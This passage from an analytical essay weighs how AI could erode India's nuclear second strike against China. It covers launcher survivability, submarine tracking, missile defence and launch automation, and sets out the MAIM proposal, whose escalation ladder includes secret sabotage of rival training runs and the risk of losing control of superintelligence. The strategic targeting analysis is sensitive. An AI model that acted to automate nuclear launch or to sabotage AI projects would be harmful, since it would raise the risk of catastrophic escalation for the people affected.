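The same average can come with very different risks. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance of destroying all 50 is p⁵⁰, where p is the chance of destroying each one. But a single cause could also expose or protect them all. A hacker might reveal every position at once, or one new kind of camouflage might fool the Chinese software everywhere. The table compares full independence with the extreme case in which all 50 survive or none do.

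| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survive, if independent | Chance that none survive, if all share a fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% | 98% |

If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', even an attacker with a 98% chance of destroying each one would probably face retaliation. It would need a 99.8% chance against each to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. If the launchers would either all survive or all be destroyed, the attacker would probably escape retaliation, but it would face the whole force if the attack failed. The reality is somewhere between these cases, and neither government can know where without a war.

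India can therefore gain more from varying how it hides and controls its launchers than from adding more of them. Fifty launchers kept in the same kind of tunnel and controlled over the same network may be less safe than 30 spread across different kinds of shelter and separate networks.

Uncertainty also deters the attacker. The border is worth very little to China compared with Chengdu or Shanghai. If losing a city is a thousand times as bad as winning a valley is good, China would need to be about 99.9% sure of success, by the earlier formula for conventional attacks. Nikita Lalwani asked whether an American president would trust an AI system that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader would have similar doubts about such a claim regarding India's weapons, and could not rehearse the attack.

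### Tracking India's submarines

Submarines are usually the safest place for nuclear weapons. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones. But searching an ocean this way would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

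Pimpale is less confident. He cites research in which radar satellites detected the surface wakes of moving submarines under certain conditions. He says satellite lasers could find even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow each one. These methods have severe limits today, so his case depends on AI making satellites and drones cheap enough to use in huge numbers.

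India's ballistic missile submarines are easier targets than the American ones usually discussed in this debate, mainly because India has so few. It reportedly commissioned its third in April 2026, and it needs three to keep one at sea at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026). With one on patrol, China would need to track that submarine and destroy the others in port. An Indian submarine also has tubes for only four or eight K-4 missiles, while an American one can carry up to 200 warheads.

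Even with the K-4, an Indian submarine could hit Beijing or Shanghai only from the northernmost part of the Bay of Bengal, which shrinks the area China has to search. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

But geography also helps India. The Bay of Bengal is close to India and far from Chinese ports, so Chinese drones would have to work for months in waters that the Indian navy patrols. Longer-range missiles would help India more than quieter propellers would, because its submarines could hide in much more of the Indian Ocean.

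### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence has usually been a bad investment against a large arsenal. In Pimpale's example, adding a missile costs an attacker $1 million, while the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, and the attacker had no such AI, defence would become cheaper than attack.

A missile defence works much better after a first strike, because it faces fewer warheads. Suppose China fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, so that 9% of warheads get through. If India launched all 64 of its longer-range warheads, about six would arrive. If only five survived a Chinese first strike and India launched them, there would be a 62% chance that none arrived.

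India's best countermeasure is the Agni-V, which is already in service and can reportedly carry up to three warheads that separate and fly to different targets. If all five surviving launchers held Agni-Vs with three warheads each, China would have to stop 15 warheads, and its chance of stopping them all would fall to 24%. But India has only eight Agni-V launchers, and they hold 24 of its 64 longer-range warheads, so China would hunt for them first.

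China has tested interceptors but is not known to have a nationwide missile defence. Building one would take years and be hard to hide. Like launchers, interceptors can all fail for the same reason, such as a new kind of decoy.

### Command systems and the decision to launch

An attacker could prevent a nuclear strike by blocking the order to fire, without destroying any missiles. Under a policy India published in 2003, only a Political Council led by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A second council, led by the national security adviser, carries out its orders. The government has also approved alternative chains of command in case an attack kills the leaders.

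Pimpale thinks an AI is unlikely to hack a nuclear warning system outright, but finds it more plausible that software as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos could confuse such a system, slow it down or make its users doubt it. Even without access to Mythos, India can protect itself with isolated networks, old-fashioned backups and couriers. It can also delay its response, because retaliation two days later still deters an attack.

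A government that doubts its orders will get through may be tempted to automate them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes this as the reasoning behind Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike destroyed the leadership. Software that only gives advice can also be dangerous. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

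China has come closer than India to publicly promising not to automate nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman notes that a Chinese white paper a year later was vaguer, calling for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear ones. China may have just reused its older wording, but it could easily have repeated the 2024 statement.

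India has made no equivalent statement. In a May 2025 paper to a UN group, it called human judgement and oversight "essential" in the use of autonomous weapons, but the paper was about weapons in general. Saalman found that Indian envoys refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. Neither India nor China has endorsed the declarations of the international summits on responsible military AI. The declaration from the second summit supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

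India's 2003 nuclear policy arguably already requires a human decision, since a council of politicians has to authorize nuclear use. It doesn't cover software that provides the council with information about what is happening. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds the same problem worldwide, where states agree on human control but not on what it means. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has so far been used in nuclear command mainly for support work such as maintenance and training.

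A retired Indian general, Prakash Menon, proposed in 2023 that India declare it will never let AI launch nuclear weapons by itself. India would give up nothing it is known to want by doing so. A matching promise from China would be hard to verify, but it would add to the very few nuclear subjects the two countries have to discuss.

### One country far ahead

All these threats would be more serious if one country had AI far better than anyone else's and used it to develop weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold. The country with the best AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once, and India might spend more to build each new launcher than that country would spend to defeat it.

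His own figures support a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for 50% to 70% of spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of this work for free. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from factories and parts. Some of it might, since he says a $100,000 satellite navigation sensor may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, but rockets would still need metal, fuel and launch pads.

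Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect countermeasures to keep up if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to respond, though they admit that a very sudden advance could change this. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, but too uncertain to justify the risk.

An American lead in AI would affect India too, even though the United States has no reason to attack it. If China feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it would probably build more warheads and keep more of them ready to fire. India would then face a larger Chinese arsenal. South Asian Voices (2026) describes India's recent changes to its nuclear forces as mainly a response to China that also alarms Pakistan, which has about 170 warheads. An American breakthrough could therefore start an unintended arms race in South Asia.

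### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A well-known proposal for preventing such a lead comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country that alone controlled such a system might invent weapons that made every other country's nuclear deterrent ineffective, and a country that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case.

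They would also have the means, because a training run needs huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or the power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres.
5. The rivals threaten or attack other targets.

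Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of wrecking an AI project before it succeeds. If every government expects a bid for dominance to be wrecked this way, none should attempt one.

The clearest trigger they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research for the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year.

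#### Could India take part?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's AI projects and sabotage them. India would struggle to see or sabotage China's.

India could learn a lot from what Chinese companies publish, but a secret state project would publish nothing. Indian hackers might spoil one training run, but stopping China's AI development would mean holding back at least half a dozen strong laboratories, defended by AI better than India's own.

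India's remaining option is to threaten Chinese data centres with missiles. Most of its long-range missiles are designed to carry nuclear warheads, and China would have only minutes to guess whether one flying towards a data centre was nuclear-armed. Since India would be risking nuclear retaliation against its cities to stop an AI system, China would have good reason to doubt the threat.

China has little reason to threaten an Indian AI project today, because no Indian company is close to a bid for dominance in AI. Sarvam's entire chip allocation could supply about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

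If an American company such as Microsoft or OpenAI trained its most advanced systems in an Indian data centre, China would have as much reason to sabotage that project as one in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large data centres far from cities for this reason, but India's main cluster is around Mumbai. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends this kind of deterrence, warns that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missile threats would be the only way left to deter them. Delhi should ask foreign companies what they plan to train before it approves very large sites.

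If China made a bid for dominance, India would rely on the United States to stop it. The Americans would act when their own interests required it, and might instead make a deal with Beijing that left India out. If the United States made the bid, India would depend on American restraint without a treaty, and would remember June's cut-off. In both cases, India's nuclear weapons would still give it some independence as long as they could survive a first strike.

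#### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the scheme would work even between the United States and China. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop. The country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the racing country has to spend heavily on protection and everyone else can take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a fair reply, but it describes how the threat could slow a race, not how it could deter a country from racing.

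Another objection is that nobody would know when to act, because progress in AI is gradual and mostly hidden, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) says rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts say it would take months or years, that vague red lines can still deter, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme.

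The last point is true, but it doesn't make the scheme work. If spies can't tell a recursion from an ordinary training run, governments may attack harmless projects and miss the dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to reduce this problem. Inspections would help India most, because it is the least able to tell the difference on its own.

India could also make more use of an alternative that relies on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND Corporation paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes making a country resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough wouldn't be decisive. The paper was written for the United States, but India can bury cables and protect launchers even if it can't sabotage a rival.

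### Which gap matters, and at what level

With AI near today's level, the military adoption gap matters more. A fairly small model can recognise a missile truck, but to destroy one China would also need enough satellites to keep watching it, fast links to its missile crews and missiles accurate enough to hit it. Progress on these could endanger some Indian launchers in a conventional war long before anyone built superintelligence.

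The development gap becomes more important once AI can do most of the engineering behind new weapons. A research lead could then become a lead in satellites, drones and interceptors within a few years, while India has taken decades to put three missile submarines to sea. The length of the lead matters as much as how capable the AI is. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is too short a time to build and launch a fleet of satellites at anything like today's pace. A five-year lead could be long enough, as could a much shorter one if AI sped up factories as well as research.

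India can keep its deterrent without matching the leading country's AI, provided no attacker can be confident of finding all of its nuclear forces. That requires more tunnels and decoys, separate communication networks, and K-4 missiles on submarines that are regularly at sea. Most of this is ordinary military engineering, but India would have to finish it before another country gained such a lead in AI.
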